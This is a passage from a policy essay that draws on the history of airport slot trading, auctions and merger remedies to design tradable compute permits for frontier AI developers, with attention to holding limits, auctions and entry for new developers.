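The firm that pays most for a licence will not necessarily do the most good with it, although economists who favour trading often assume it will. *On the Efficiency of Competitive Markets for Operating Licenses* (Borenstein, 1988) showed that both government sales and resale by holders can fail to put licences to the use that benefits society most. Firms bid according to profit, and the most profitable use can be quite different from the most beneficial one.

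Competition is one reason. Suppose an incumbent earns M if it keeps a newcomer out and D if the newcomer gets the permits, and the newcomer would earn E. The newcomer will pay at most E. The incumbent will pay up to M − D, even if it has no use for the permits itself. The newcomer wins only if

E > M − D, or equivalently D + E > M

The two firms together would have to earn more as competitors than the incumbent earns alone. Competition usually lowers prices, so this is likely only if the newcomer is much more efficient or sells something different. Customers would gain from the lower prices, but neither bid includes that gain.

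Buying permits just to block a newcomer is less attractive with five incumbents, because the buyer would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with the other four. Refusing to sell is cheaper, since an incumbent gives up only the price it was offered, and all five might refuse without discussing it.

Bids also don't reflect most of the danger to the public. A developer that spends a fifth of its compute on monitoring earns less from each permit than one that spends nothing, so the second can afford to bid more. Licensing should exclude the worst developers, but unless permits also carry safety conditions, trading would favour the less careful of the rest.

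Spreading permits more widely is not always better. *Competitive Effects of Exchanges or Sales of Airport Landing Slots* (2017) presents a model in which moving slots from larger to smaller holders benefits passengers and society as a whole, although airlines may serve fewer routes. This result can reverse if each route has a high fixed cost. A frontier model has a very high fixed cost, and ten developers that each train a similar model use ten times as much compute as one. A regulator could therefore reasonably approve some sales from small developers to large ones, especially if the seller no longer had any hope of reaching the frontier.

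The CMA doubted that efficient secondary trading was feasible at airports or would solve their competition problems. Its doubts apply more strongly to compute, which would have far fewer buyers and sellers.

### Terms of a permit sale

A developer should be able to sell either its FLOP allowance for this year or its continuing share of the cap. If the regulator withdraws 10% of permits every year, the withdrawals must continue after a sale. Otherwise, two incumbents could swap permits and have them treated as new.

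The withdrawals would also make permits cheaper. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent right worth $45 million a year is worth $450 million today. If it shrinks by 10% a year, its value is

45 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 225

or $225 million. The newcomer needs half as much money up front, though it gets a right that fades.

Lower prices would also limit borrowing against permits. In 2025 Virgin Atlantic raised $745 million in loans secured on its Heathrow slots. If banks lent on that scale against compute permits, they would join the developers in opposing any cut to the cap. The FAA described slots as operating privileges, not property, and kept the right to take them back. A compute regulator should write the same terms into every permit.

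American law let banks and other outsiders own slots, and financial institutions supplied most of the slots in Fukui's sales data. Letting anyone hold compute permits would similarly create more sellers. A charity could buy permits and leave them unused to reduce frontier training. But an incumbent could quietly fund such a charity to keep permits from a rival, or an investor could hoard them and wait for a desperate buyer.

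It seems safer to let only licensed developers buy, with an exception for applicants. Under European slot rules, a coordinator can provisionally give slots to an airline that is still setting itself up, but takes them back on 31 January, before the summer season, if the airline has no licence and is unlikely to get one in time. A newcomer could similarly agree to buy permits on condition that it gets its licence by a set date, so it would not have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on permits it might never be able to use.

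The regulator should also decide what happens to a developer's permits when it fails. Monarch, a British airline, collapsed in October 2017 and then claimed its slots for the next summer. It had no aircraft and no plans to fly, but wanted to exchange the slots for worthless ones plus cash for its creditors. The High Court held in *Monarch Airlines –v- Airport Coordination* (2017) that permitting a secondary market did not mean extending it to insolvent companies in such circumstances. The Court of Appeal disagreed with its reading of the law and held that Monarch was still an air carrier. Letting creditors sell a bankrupt airline's slots takes away one of a newcomer's few chances to get any, so a failed developer's permits should go to the pool.

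### Leases, limits and prices

Leases suit a developer that needs permits for one large run. It could rent them for a year, and the owner would keep its long-term share. But leases also let an incumbent choose its competitors. It could rent permits cheaply to a start-up that it partly owns and refuse an independent one, or decline to renew a start-up's lease once its models became too good. The regulator could require every lease to last at least as long as a training run, and make developers advertise permits publicly before leasing them to a partner. The FAA planned a similar advertising rule for slot subleases in 2008, using a bulletin board that it would run.

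A limit on holdings would do more to stop one developer from buying out the rest. The US note to the OECD suggested that governments consider firm limits on how many slots one airline may acquire. For compute, a 30% limit would let four developers hold all the permits. The limit has to be below 25% to guarantee at least five holders. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would start above that if permits followed Epoch AI's estimates of their compute. The regulator could forbid them to buy more until the yearly withdrawals had brought them under the limit. At 10% a year, OpenAI's 28% would fall to under 23% in two years if it won back none of the withdrawn permits. Leased permits should count towards the limit of the developer that uses them.

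Airlines have mostly traded Heathrow slots in private. They do not have to publish what they pay, so researchers have had to rely on press reports and a few confidential deals. ACL's trading portal lets airlines post offers confidentially, according to ACL's *Slot trading*. The Department for Transport's *Airport slot allocation reform* proposes a public register, a single platform for all British slot trades and stronger oversight. Rudran, presenting for the CMA, suggested setting up a notice board for sales and publishing average prices.

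Compute permits should have a public register of sales from the start. A newcomer needs to know what a fair price is, and an incumbent that has turned down several times that price would find it hard to deny that it was hoarding. Averages would hide little in a market with two or three sales a year, so the regulator might as well publish each price. It could delay publication by a few months, because a purchase large enough for a frontier run would tell rivals when to expect a new model. Hiding bidders' identities from the seller would make it harder to show a newcomer's offer to the incumbent with the most to lose, though with so few buyers the seller might guess who was bidding.

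### Buying the whole company

None of these limits would work if a developer could avoid them by buying the company that holds the permits. European rules let slots pass to a new owner in a takeover. According to mba's *Demand Increasing at Slot Coordinated UK Airports*, slots were part of the reason easyJet bought its competitor GB Airways in 2007 and British Airways' parent bought its competitor bmi.

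AI companies also merge and change owners, as xAI did when it became part of SpaceX. The regulator should treat a change of control as a sale of permits. The buyer would need approval, the limit on holdings would apply to the combined group, and any excess would go to the pool. Competition authorities already make some merging airlines surrender slots, but they may take a long time to review a merger and may not examine a small one. A fixed rule is quicker, and a buyer would know in advance that it can't keep permits above the limit.

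Some deals would still get through. A large developer could hire most of a small one's researchers and lease its permits, leaving a company that exists mainly on paper. Counting leased permits towards the limit would stop the largest developers from doing this, but not a medium-sized one whose total stayed below it.

### Renting chips

A private market in compute already exists. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) writes that an AI company's chief operating officer buys compute by calling a provider such as Amazon Web Services or CoreWeave and asking for a price. Nearly every contract is custom, so buyers struggle to compare offers.

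In 2025, Auctionomics, the company of Nobel Prize-winning auction designer Paul Milgrom, announced a plan to build a compute exchange with OneChronos, which runs smart markets. Buyers would describe every combination they would accept, such as fewer hours on Nvidia's B200 chips or more hours on older H100s at a slightly lower price. The exchange would find the best overall match. Buyers could resell time they no longer needed, and futures contracts would let them fix a price in advance. Salmon argues that investors will not put trillions of dollars into data centres without some way like this to limit their risk.

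Permits may not trade as freely as chip time. When chips are scarce, their price rises and manufacturers eventually make more, but a higher permit price would not create more permits. xAI was willing to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Refusing would not have kept Anthropic away from the frontier for long, because Anthropic could have looked for chips elsewhere. xAI could also buy more chips for itself. Under a fixed cap on permits, xAI would have been giving a rival something that neither company could replace.

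A newcomer would need both chips and permits. A better chip market would let it rent enough chips for one training run instead of building a data centre. The cap would probably make chips cheaper, because developers would need fewer of them for training. Some of the money that now goes to chipmakers and cloud companies would then go to whoever held the permits, which gives incumbents another reason to want permits given out for free.

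The all-or-nothing bid is the most useful feature to borrow from the planned exchange. Because permits are interchangeable, a newcomer could buy enough for a training run from several sellers more easily than an airline can assemble the slots for a timetable. But if it buys from them one at a time, the last seller can demand almost any price, since the permits already bought are of little use without the rest. A bid that takes effect only if the whole amount is available at an acceptable price would solve that problem, though the newcomer would still need incumbents that are willing to sell.

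## Should permits be auctioned?

A regulator should auction some permits every year but should not begin by auctioning every permit under the cap. Economists have recommended slot auctions since the 1970s, but governments have held almost none. The most carefully prepared auction, in New York, was called off before anyone could bid. China held an auction, and its four largest airline groups won every slot on offer.

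### Why a landing is worthless without a take-off

Economists found it easy to criticize the airline committees that divided American airport slots until 1985. Grether, Isaac and Plott (1979) assessed the committees in *Alternative Methods of Allocating Airport Slots*, written for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airline routes and fares. Committees put pressure on the airlines with the most slots, kept large and medium-sized airlines from growing even when growth made economic sense, and let newcomers in whether or not they were efficient. Newcomers fared better under committees than they have under grandfathering. But committees also gave competitors a place to make and enforce anticompetitive agreements, which is a good reason not to let five AI developers negotiate how to divide a cap among themselves.

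Grether and his co-authors recommended regular sealed-bid auctions in which every winner pays the same price, followed by a computerised resale market. They also wanted penalties for hoarding and a gradual start. Their second choice was a lottery followed by resale. Experiments suggested that the auction would achieve nearly 100% of the possible economic gains. But experimenters usually tell each subject what a slot is worth, so we can learn little from these experiments about how much an incumbent would pay to keep a rival out.

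Selling slots one at a time can also leave an airline with a slot it cannot use. Suppose an airline would earn $10 million from landing at eight and taking off at nine, and nothing from either slot alone. It bids $5 million for each. If it wins the eight o'clock slot but a rival takes the nine o'clock slot for $6 million, it has paid $5 million for nothing. An airline that foresees this may bid too little and lose a pair of slots that it would have used better than anyone else. Economists call this the exposure problem. An AI developer would face this problem if it needed 100 units of compute for a training run and won only 50.

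Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin (1982), in *A Combinatorial Auction Mechanism for Airport Time Slot Allocation*, designed a sealed-bid auction in which airlines bid on packages of slots. A bidder gets either the whole package or nothing, so it can't end up with only some of the slots it needs. An algorithm finds the set of compatible bids with the highest total value, then calculates slot prices that determine what the winners pay. In laboratory trials with paid subjects, package bidding came closer to the best possible allocation than separate auctions for each slot did.

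### The New York plan

The FAA proposed slot auctions in 1980 but dropped the idea in 1985, because the agency would have needed a new law to collect and spend the proceeds. It considered auctions again when Congress ordered an end to the old slot limits at LaGuardia by 2007.

The government first paid for a mock auction, described in *Market-Based Alternatives for Managing Congestion at New York's LaGuardia Airport* (Ball, Ausubel and colleagues, 2007). In February 2005, airline executives and officials spent two days running six fictitious airlines and bidding for five-year slot leases. In each round, the auctioneer announced prices, the teams named the slots they wanted, and prices rose wherever demand exceeded supply. The full design ends with a round of sealed bids for packages of slots. An activity rule stops bidders from waiting until the last minute, because anyone who asks for little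 early on cannot ask for much later.

The rehearsal exposed a flaw in how the leases were assigned expiry dates. About a fifth were to expire each year, but some large airlines ended up with too many leases ending early or too many ending late. The researchers had to devise a new algorithm to fix this. The problem would be trivial to solve for compute, because a regulator can give every developer's permits the same mix of dates.

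The FAA issued its final rules in October 2008. Under the *Congestion Management Rule for LaGuardia Airport* (2008), airlines would have kept about 85% of the slots on free ten-year leases. The FAA would have retired 5% to reduce delays and auctioned the other 10% over five years. Each airline would have chosen half of the slots it gave up, and the FAA would have chosen the rest so that some came up for sale in every peak hour. Under the *Congestion Management Rule for John F. Kennedy International Airport and Newark Liberty* (2008), each airline would have kept its first 20 slots at each airport and lost a tenth of the others over five years. Airlines would not have had to pass a usage test for the slots they bought.

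The FAA planned the first sale for 12 January 2009. It would have offered at least 24 slots at LaGuardia and about 18 at each of the other airports, according to *Auctions as a Vehicle to Reduce Airport Delays and Achieve Value Capture* (Cohen, Coughlin and Ott, 2009). Airlines would have made sealed bids on packages of slots in a single round. Because 24 different slots can be combined into about 16.8 million packages (2^24 − 1), the FAA limited each bidder to 2,000 bids.

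An auction for compute would avoid most of this complexity. If a regulator sold 24 identical blocks of FLOP, a bidder would only have to say what it would pay for one block, for two, and so on up to 24.

The FAA's seminar for bidders explained what winners would pay with an example in which five bidders compete for two slots, A and B:

| Bidder | Wants | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 28 |
| 2 | B | 20 |
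| 3 | A and B together | 32 |
| 4 | A | 14 |
| 5 | B | 12 |

Bidders 1 and 2 win because their bids total 48, more than any other combination. They pay less than they bid. If each paid only enough to beat the rival for its own slot, they would pay 14 and 12, or 26 in all. But bidder 3 offered 32 for the pair and could reasonably object, so the winners must pay 32 between them. The FAA would have split the extra 6 equally, so bidder 1 would pay 17 and bidder 2 would pay 15.

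Bidder 3 might be a leading AI developer that wants two blocks of compute, and bidders 1 and 2 smaller developers that want one each. Together, the small developers can outbid the large one without having met. Because they pay less than they bid, they have less reason to understate what the compute is worth to them. Each would still like the other to pay more of the 32 they pay in total.

### Who owned the slots?

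The airlines' trade association sued to stop the auctions. It called them an "ideological experiment" that would have raised fares, reduced service and confiscated airlines' property, Business Travel News reports. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs the three airports, had threatened to turn away flights that used auctioned slots, according to The Bond Buyer's *GAO Nixes FAA Flight Auctions*. Virgin America, a young airline that stood to gain from the sale, was unusual in backing the FAA's legal position.

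The legal dispute was over whether slots were property and, if so, whose. The airlines' association argued that they belonged to the airlines. The Port Authority argued that they were not property, while American Airlines thought they belonged to the Port Authority. The FAA had told airlines in 1985 that a slot was an operating privilege, not a property right, but it now argued that slots were property and that it could lease them to the highest bidder.

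GAO's *Federal Aviation Administration* (2008), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office, concluded that the FAA had no legal power to auction slots. GAO reasoned that a slot is a regulatory licence, and that the laws letting the FAA lease property covered ordinary property such as buildings, equipment and patents. The proceeds would also have been a new user fee, which Congress had forbidden in every budget since 1998. GAO did not assess whether the auctions would have worked, and it has supported considering market methods where an agency has the legal power to use them.

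The FAA published its rules ten days later anyway. On 8 December 2008 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit suspended them pending a full review (*Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Federal Aviation Administration*, 2008). In March 2009 Congress banned slot auctions for the rest of the fiscal year. The new administration withdrew the rules that October, citing the ban and the state of the economy (FAA, 2009). All five sets of comments on the LaGuardia withdrawal supported it.

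Nobody therefore knows whether the auctions would have brought in new airlines. A compute regulator could easily avoid the legal problem, since the law that creates permits can also authorise the government to sell them and specify where the money goes. The political problem is harder. The airlines fought a plan that let them keep 85% of LaGuardia's slots for free, partly because they had spent decades trading slots, borrowing against them and listing them as assets. If a regulator plans to auction permits eventually, it should announce this before it gives any away.

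### Guangzhou's auction and Shanghai's lottery

China had an easier task because it offered new slots rather than taking existing ones from airlines. In December 2015 its aviation regulator auctioned nine pairs of domestic slots at Guangzhou, each for three years. The South China Morning Post's *Hammer set to fall in China's first airport slot auction* explains that each pair combined a landing with a take-off. Selling the two together solved the exposure problem, the risk of winning one without the other, without package bids.

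The sale took four hours. The highest price, 90.99 million yuan (about $14 million), bought a landing at 14:00 and a take-off at 15:00 (ChinaTravelNews, *Baiyun Airport debuts domestic flight slot auction*, 2016). The nine pairs raised 550 million yuan in all (Wang, *Big airlines dominate first airport slot auction*, 2015). That is about $3.1 million a year for an average pair.

All seven airlines that won slots in the auction were among China's four largest airlines or their affiliates, according to Airwise's *State-Owned Carriers Sweep China Airport Slot Auction* (2015). Some people had expected the auction to give small private airlines a fairer chance. The highest bidder, Urumqi Air, was a subsidiary of Hainan Airlines. An AI developer could similarly bid through a start-up that it controls, so an auction's rules should treat each corporate group as one bidder.

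At Shanghai's Pudong airport, the regulator used a lottery to allocate 14 slots, also for three-year terms. One draw set the order of three groups of airlines, and a second matched airlines to slots. China Daily (2016) expected about half of the slots to go to airlines based in Shanghai, so the allocation was not entirely independent of which airlines were already there.

In Aviation Week's *China gambles on slot auctions*, IATA called the Chinese trial a worrying precedent because an airline that won a slot at one airport might not get the matching slot at the other end of the route. AI developers would not have this problem. The Guangzhou sale's winners are much better documented than its later effects on fares or competition, so the sale is mainly evidence about who wins an auction when newcomers have no protection.

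### British proposals for new capacity

Britain has also considered auctions. Toru Delibasi and Frizlen list them among the options in the government's consultation on slot reform, and think a well-designed auction could work in principle. Auctions would most naturally start with new capacity, such as another runway, because the government could sell those slots without taking any from airlines. Mondaq warns that wider auctions could disrupt schedules and provoke retaliation from other countries. As of May 2026, the review of slot rules was still only an intention, and Britain had not adopted auctions.

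A regulator that capped compute for safety might never have new capacity to sell, as an airport does when it adds a runway. It would then have to withdraw permits from incumbents to have any to auction, which is another reason to start the yearly withdrawals in the first year.

### One big sale or a sale every year

A large advantage of auctioning the whole cap at the start is that developers would have no reason to train more before the cap to claim a larger share, since past use would earn them no permits. Grandfathering 90% of the cap and auctioning 10% would leave most of that incentive in place.

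Selling all the permits in a single auction would still be reckless. A leading developer could lose most of its frontier compute at once, perhaps halfway through a training run. Incumbents would fight the law. If the permits were permanent, bidders would have to guess what frontier compute will be worth in ten years, though few can predict its value next year. A company founded soon after the auction would have to buy permits from the winners.

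In *The use of auctions for allocating airport access rights*, Ball, Berardino and Hansen (2018) favour periodic auctions of limited-term leases at airports. The case is stronger for compute. The regulator could give most permits to incumbents free at first, withdraw 10% of what they still hold each year, and auction the withdrawn permits on three-year leases. Sales would grow from 10% of the cap in the first year to 17.3% in the fourth, when the regulator would auction another 7.3% from the incumbents plus the 10% whose leases had just expired.

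Short permits are also much cheaper to buy. If the right worth $45 million a year in the earlier examples lasted only three years, its value at the same discount rate would be

45 × (1 − 1.1^(−3)) / 0.10 ≈ 112

or about $112 million, compared with $450 million for a permanent one. A newcomer would need to raise a quarter as much money to make an equally good offer. The regulator could reduce the sum further by collecting payment yearly, provided it takes a deposit and penalises bidders who default. Ball, Ausubel and colleagues suggest deposits of 5–10% of the expected price.

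The amount auctioned matters more for compute than it did in New York, where the FAA kept the sales small to avoid disrupting schedules. An airline can start with one daily flight, but a developer needs enough permits for a frontier run. If a run takes 6% of the cap and the regulator auctions 10%, only one newcomer can win enough that year. The FAA planned to let airlines sell their own slots in its auctions, at or above a minimum price they set, and keep the proceeds. A compute regulator could do the same, letting a newcomer buy a package that combines withdrawn permits with some that an incumbent wants to sell.

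### Sealed bids and a minimum price

Open bidding helps when bidders are unsure what something is worth, because they can watch the price rise and change their plans. But it also lets them signal to each other through their bids. In 1999 Germany auctioned ten blocks of mobile phone spectrum and required each new bid to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz for five of the blocks and 20 million for the other five. Since 18.18 plus 10% is about 20, its main rival understood this as an offer for each company to take five blocks at 20 million, and the auction ended after two rounds.

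Ball, Ausubel and colleagues would make this harder by publishing prices and total demand after each round, but not who bid for what. That might be enough at an airport with 20 airlines, but if only five developers were bidding, each could subtract its own demand from the total and make a decent guess about the rest. The FAA's single round of sealed bids seems safer. It also gives a newcomer some chance of outbidding an incumbent, who can't see the newcomer's offer and top it. A public register of permit sales would give bidders some of the price information they lose by having only one round.

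Sealed bids would not stop developers from agreeing beforehand to bid low, so the regulator should set a minimum price. It can refuse lower bids and let the permits lapse, because unsold permits serve the cap's purpose of reducing frontier training. Developers who know this will find collusion less profitable. By contrast, the FAA did not want a minimum price that might leave airport slots unsold, because an unused slot at a full airport helps no one except perhaps people living nearby.

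### Would the richest developers win everything?

Without further rules, incumbents would probably outbid newcomers for permits. Guangzhou's airport slot auction suggests this, and an incumbent may bid more simply to protect the profits it already earns.

Spectrum auctions can protect newcomers by limiting how much one company can buy and by reserving some lots for them. Britain did both in 2000, when it sold five licences for 3G mobile networks. No company could win more than one, and the government reserved the largest for a newcomer, so the four existing operators could not shut out a fifth. The newcomer's network, Three, competed with them for more than 20 years. The sale raised £22.5 billion, which shows that an auction can protect a newcomer and still raise substantial revenue.

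The holding limit suggested for permit sales would work for auctions too. It would probably keep OpenAI and Google DeepMind from bidding at first, leaving three large incumbents and any newcomers. A reserved lot would help most if it were big enough for a frontier run, since several small lots might go to different companies that could never use them.

These rules do not favour careful developers, and less careful ones could outbid them in an auction as easily as in a resale market. The FAA's *Auction Procedures for Allocating Slots at LaGuardia, John F. Kennedy International* (2008) restricted bidding to airlines that already had operating certificates. A compute auction could admit licence applicants as well as licence holders, with applicants bidding on the same conditional terms as in permit sales.

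### Would customers pay for it?

Cohen and colleagues explain that when a cap fixes the number of flights at a full airport, a charge on slots takes money from whoever holds them without changing how many flights there are. An airline with free slots already charges what passengers are willing to pay, which is a reason to doubt the airlines' prediction that New York's auctions would raise fares. AI developers would presumably make a similar prediction about subscription prices.

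The same should be roughly true of compute. A cap may well make the best models scarcer and more expensive, but giving the permits away would not bring prices back down. Auctioning them mainly affects whether developers or the public get the extra profit from scarcity.

If permits are auctioned, developers that are short of cash might cut research to pay for them, because raising prices would drive customers away. Safety research is an obvious candidate for cuts because it brings in the least revenue. A developer that has borrowed heavily to buy a permit may also be reluctant to leave it unused during a safety pause. Yearly payments would ease both problems a little, and the pause rules suggested earlier would at least protect a paused developer's claim to future compute. A regulator worried about safety budgets could require a minimum level of safety spending.

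### Where the money goes

Grether and his co-authors wanted auction money to pay for more airport capacity, and the FAA wanted to spend it on reducing congestion around New York. Neither idea suits a cap meant to limit training. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a tradable permit system for compute and would spend the revenue on audits, model evaluation and other safety work, particularly in countries that can't do it themselves. This is a better use, but if the evaluators' budget rose with every permit sold, they would have a financial reason to want a looser cap.

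A finance ministry could develop the same interest, but it would not always gain from selling more permits. If the regulator cuts the number for sale by 10%, revenue still rises as long as the price goes up by more than about 11%, which is plausible when five rich developers need permits. The EU's carbon market is somewhat reassuring, because governments there earn billions of euros from selling allowances and have still tightened the cap. Christoph notes that the EU issued too many permits at first and prices crashed before it tightened the cap, and that the emissions the market covers have since fallen by about 47%.

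The safest arrangement would give evaluators a fixed budget that does not depend on auction revenue, send the remaining revenue to the treasury, and let a separate body set the cap. The law should also forbid the government from raising the cap to meet a revenue target, although a government determined to raise it could cite a different reason.

The FAA also considered an alternative version of its LaGuardia plan, under which it would have auctioned 20% of the slots and paid the proceeds, minus its costs, to the airlines that had held them. Paying AI developers for permits they had received free would be hard to defend to taxpayers. But it would weaken the complaint about confiscation and let the regulator auction twice as many permits. If incumbents had enough votes in the legislature to block an auction, it might be worth paying them a declining share of the proceeds for the first three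 or four years.

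## How can a new developer get in?

A new frontier AI developer needs enough permits for a whole training run and needs to keep them for several years. Airports have mostly offered newcomers much less. Their priority rule for newcomers gives a new airline a few slots, often at poor hours, and has made little difference at the fullest airports. Newcomers have done better when a regulator got them dozens of slots at once, but regulators have done this mainly when two large airlines wanted to merge.

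### Half of a very small pool

An airline used to qualify for a share of the half of the pool reserved for new entrants only if it had fewer than five slots at the airport that day. The tenth edition of the worldwide guidelines raised this limit to fewer than seven, according to IATA's *Overview WSG Strategic Review*. Britain followed with *The Airports Slot Allocation (Alleviation of Usage Requirements etc.) Regulations 2025*. The EU temporarily adopted a similar definition during the pandemic. ACI EUROPE, the European airports' association, notes that the EU version excluded any airline whose corporate group held more than 10% of the airport's slots that day, so a large airline could not claim priority through a small subsidiary.

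An airline with priority can now build up three daily return flights instead of two. British Airways holds the equivalent of 356 at Heathrow.

The Department for Transport reported in its impact assessment that more than 99.5% of Heathrow's slots are allocated by historic precedence. That would leave all newcomers together with fewer than two daily return flights. A single airline could take all of them and still count as a new entrant, so raising the new-entrant limit from five slots to seven mostly lets more airlines compete for the same few slots.

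Newcomers also tend to get slots at bad times. Under the old guidelines, an airline that wanted to move one of its existing slots to a better hour had priority over a newcomer asking for that hour. IATA reports that the guidelines now treat the two requests equally. But the Department for Transport listed ending this priority among its possible reforms, so British incumbents apparently still had first choice of any good hour that became available.

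An airline soon loses its priority if it grows. Once it has eight slots a day, it has to apply for the other half of the pool, alongside airlines that have hundreds. The rule therefore stops helping an airline at about the point where it might start to compete. An AI developer would have the same problem if its priority ended before it had enough compute for a frontier run.

### LaGuardia in 2000

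Congress tried to get around the slot shortage at LaGuardia by letting newcomers in above the limit. A 2000 law set an end date for the airport's slot limits and, until then, created two groups of exemptions, one for airlines with few or no slots and another for flights to smaller airports in aircraft with fewer than 71 seats.

Officials could not ration these exemptions, which by law "must be granted" to any qualifying newcomer, according to the Federal Register (2001), the US government's official journal. An airline only had to certify that it met the criteria and contact the FAA about a start date. When the U.S. Department of Transportation issued the orders, it said six airlines had already announced new or expanded flights between LaGuardia and 32 cities.

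Exempt flights rose sharply throughout the year and caused gridlock, as the FAA later acknowledged in the Federal Register (2008). In September, LaGuardia accounted for 25% of all flight delays in the country, up from 10% a year earlier, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The Port Authority tried to impose a moratorium on new flights and asked the FAA for help. In November the FAA announced a lottery in *High Density Airports; Notice of Lottery of Slot Exemptions at LaGuardia Airport* (2000) and held the draw on 4 December.

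The FAA capped the exemptions at 159 and divided them almost equally between newcomers and small-community flights, according to the Federal Register (2005). FlightGlobal reports that the cap meant cancelling more than 200 exemptions at peak hours. Airlines that had asked for fewer than 20 slots got all of them. Four airlines that had asked for more had to cut back: Delta Connection, US Airways Express, Continental Express and American Eagle.

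All four were regional brands of large airlines. Congress had based the small-community exemption on the size of the plane, not the size of the company behind it, so incumbents could expand at LaGuardia by flying small jets. More recent exemptions have also gone to incumbents. In 2024 Congress ordered ten more exemptions at Reagan National, and the Department of Transportation tentatively gave one round trip each to Alaska, American, Delta, Southwest and United, according to AAAE's *DOT Tentatively Grants DCA Slot Exemptions for New Nonstop Roundtrip Service* (2024).

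The delays made the mistake at LaGuardia obvious within months. A compute regulator that exempted too many training runs would have no such visible warning.

### Slots given up in mergers

American Airlines and US Airways announced a merger in February 2013. Together they would have held 591 of the 881 daily slots at Reagan National. The Justice Department sued in August, arguing that the merger would end competition between the two on more than a thousand city pairs and make it easier for the remaining big airlines to coordinate fares (OECD, *Relief in Airline Merger Cases*, 2014). The parties settled in November, before trial. The merged airline had to sell 104 slots at Reagan National and 34 at LaGuardia, and only low-cost airlines could apply for them.

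| Recipient | Slots at Reagan National | Slots at LaGuardia |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 56 | 22 |
| JetBlue | 40 | 0 |
| Virgin America | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 104 | 34 |

Southwest's 56 slots at Reagan National allowed 28 daily return flights, more than nine times as many as an airline can build up under the new entrant rule. The buyers paid a total of $425 million, about $3 million a slot. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) called these slots "otherwise unobtainable" and predicted that low-cost airlines would carry millions of new passengers a year. The merged airline still had about 55% of Reagan National's slots.

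Ali (2022), in *Essays in Competition Economics*, estimated that the merger and the slot sale together raised consumer surplus on Reagan National routes by about 25%, or $7.12 per one-way trip. (Consumer surplus is what passengers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.) The median fare fell and more people flew. To separate the two effects, Ali simulated the merger without the slot sale and concluded that the sale accounted for the gain. In the simulation, airlines could change their prices but not their schedules, so it probably captures only part of how they would have responded.

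Not all passengers benefited. On routes where American and US Airways had competed before the merger, return fares at Reagan National rose by about 5% relative to unaffected routes elsewhere. On the airport's other routes they fell by about 8%. Southwest and JetBlue chose routes they expected to make money on, and these were often not the ones where the merger had removed a competitor.

Ali also estimated that one more slot was worth $153 a flight to US Airways and $852 to Southwest. On those figures, a private sale could have made both airlines better off, yet it took a lawsuit to move the slots. A compute regulator therefore should not wait for leading developers to sell compute to newcomers.

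European regulators have been less successful with the same remedy. Aviation Strategy's *EC competition policy* reports an analysis of seven European routes affected by five mergers in which airlines had to offer slots to rivals. Competition did not return to its earlier level on any of the seven routes. Low-cost airlines were the most likely entrants, but the slots often did not suit them. According to LexBlog's *Lufthansa ITA a new era of stringent airline merger remedies* (2024), nobody had yet claimed the slots Lufthansa offered when it bought Swiss in 2005 and Brussels Airlines in 2009. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2024 that slot remedies work only in "very specific circumstances".

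When Lufthansa wanted a stake in ITA, the Italian state airline, the European Commission therefore required the two airlines to give up more slots at Milan's Linate airport than the routes in question needed, so that a rival could establish a lasting base there (*Commission clears proposed acquisition of stake in ITA Airways by Lufthansa*, 2024). A rival also got access to ITA's domestic flights for connecting passengers. Lufthansa could not complete the deal until the Commission had approved the rivals. EasyJet took the short-haul package and planned to base eight aircraft at Linate and Rome, three of them rented from ITA with crews, according to ch-aviation's *EU approves remedy takers for Lufthansa ITA takeover*. McNelis (2024) explains in *Recent EU airline merger remedies aim to shift the risk* that such terms make the merging airlines bear the risk that no competitor appears.

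Korean Air faced even stricter terms when it bought its rival Asiana. It could not close the deal until T'way, a low-cost airline, was flying all four European routes that worried the Commission, as LexBlog reports. Korean Air also promised T'way aircraft, flight crew and maintenance, according to ch-aviation's *EC concludes review of Korean Air Asiana merger*.

T'way then lost money for five quarters in a row, and by June 2025 it owed more than it owned. BizHankook's *Even the Long-Awaited European Routes Fall Short* lists small planes, the closure of Russian airspace and limits on fares from the Korean competition authority among the causes. The airline's plans for summer 2026 included cutting Frankfurt from seven flights a week to four and Barcelona from four to two, according to AeroRoutes' *T’way Air NS26 Additional Europe Service Changes* (2026). Virgin America, one of the three recipients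 in the American settlement, had merged into Alaska Airlines by 2016. A regulator that brings in one new developer should expect a fair chance that the developer will fail or be bought within a few years.

### How much compute a newcomer needs

Developers rarely publish the size of their latest runs, so any estimate of what a competitive one takes is rough. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. In 90 days the Colossus 1 data centre, with its 300,000 H100-equivalents, could perform

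300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 9 × 10^26

operations. A run of 10^27 FLOP would therefore take all of Colossus 1 for a little over three months. That is ten times the threshold in California's and New York's laws, and it is a reasonable guess at the least a newcomer would need for a competitive model at the end of 2026, though it may well be too low.

The newcomer would also need compute for experiments. If the experiments take twice as much compute as the final run, the total is 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

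To express this as a share of a cap, suppose the government limits frontier compute to what the five leading American developers could have used for development at the end of 2025. If each spent half its compute on development, roughly as OpenAI did, the cap would be about 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP a year. The newcomer would need 8% of that, compared with the 10% that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, would have. If the government halved the cap, the newcomer would need 16%, unless the incumbents' largest runs shrank too.

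Suppose the regulator copies the airport rule. It withdraws 10% of permits in the first year, reserves half of them for newcomers, and divides that 5% equally among 20 start-ups. Each gets about 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of what one competitive training run needs, even before experiments. None of the start-ups could train a frontier model, though the regulator could report all 20 as new entrants.

A new developer may need less compute if it finds more efficient ways to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 with roughly a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 did at least as well on many tests. But incumbents can copy a published method and run it with far more compute, so efficiency alone may not keep a newcomer at the frontier for long.

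Permits are also only part of the cost. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 3 × 10^27 FLOP costs about $4 billion. A new developer would need chips, researchers and patient investors, just as T'way needed planes and crews as well as slots.

### Reserved blocks, limits and exemptions

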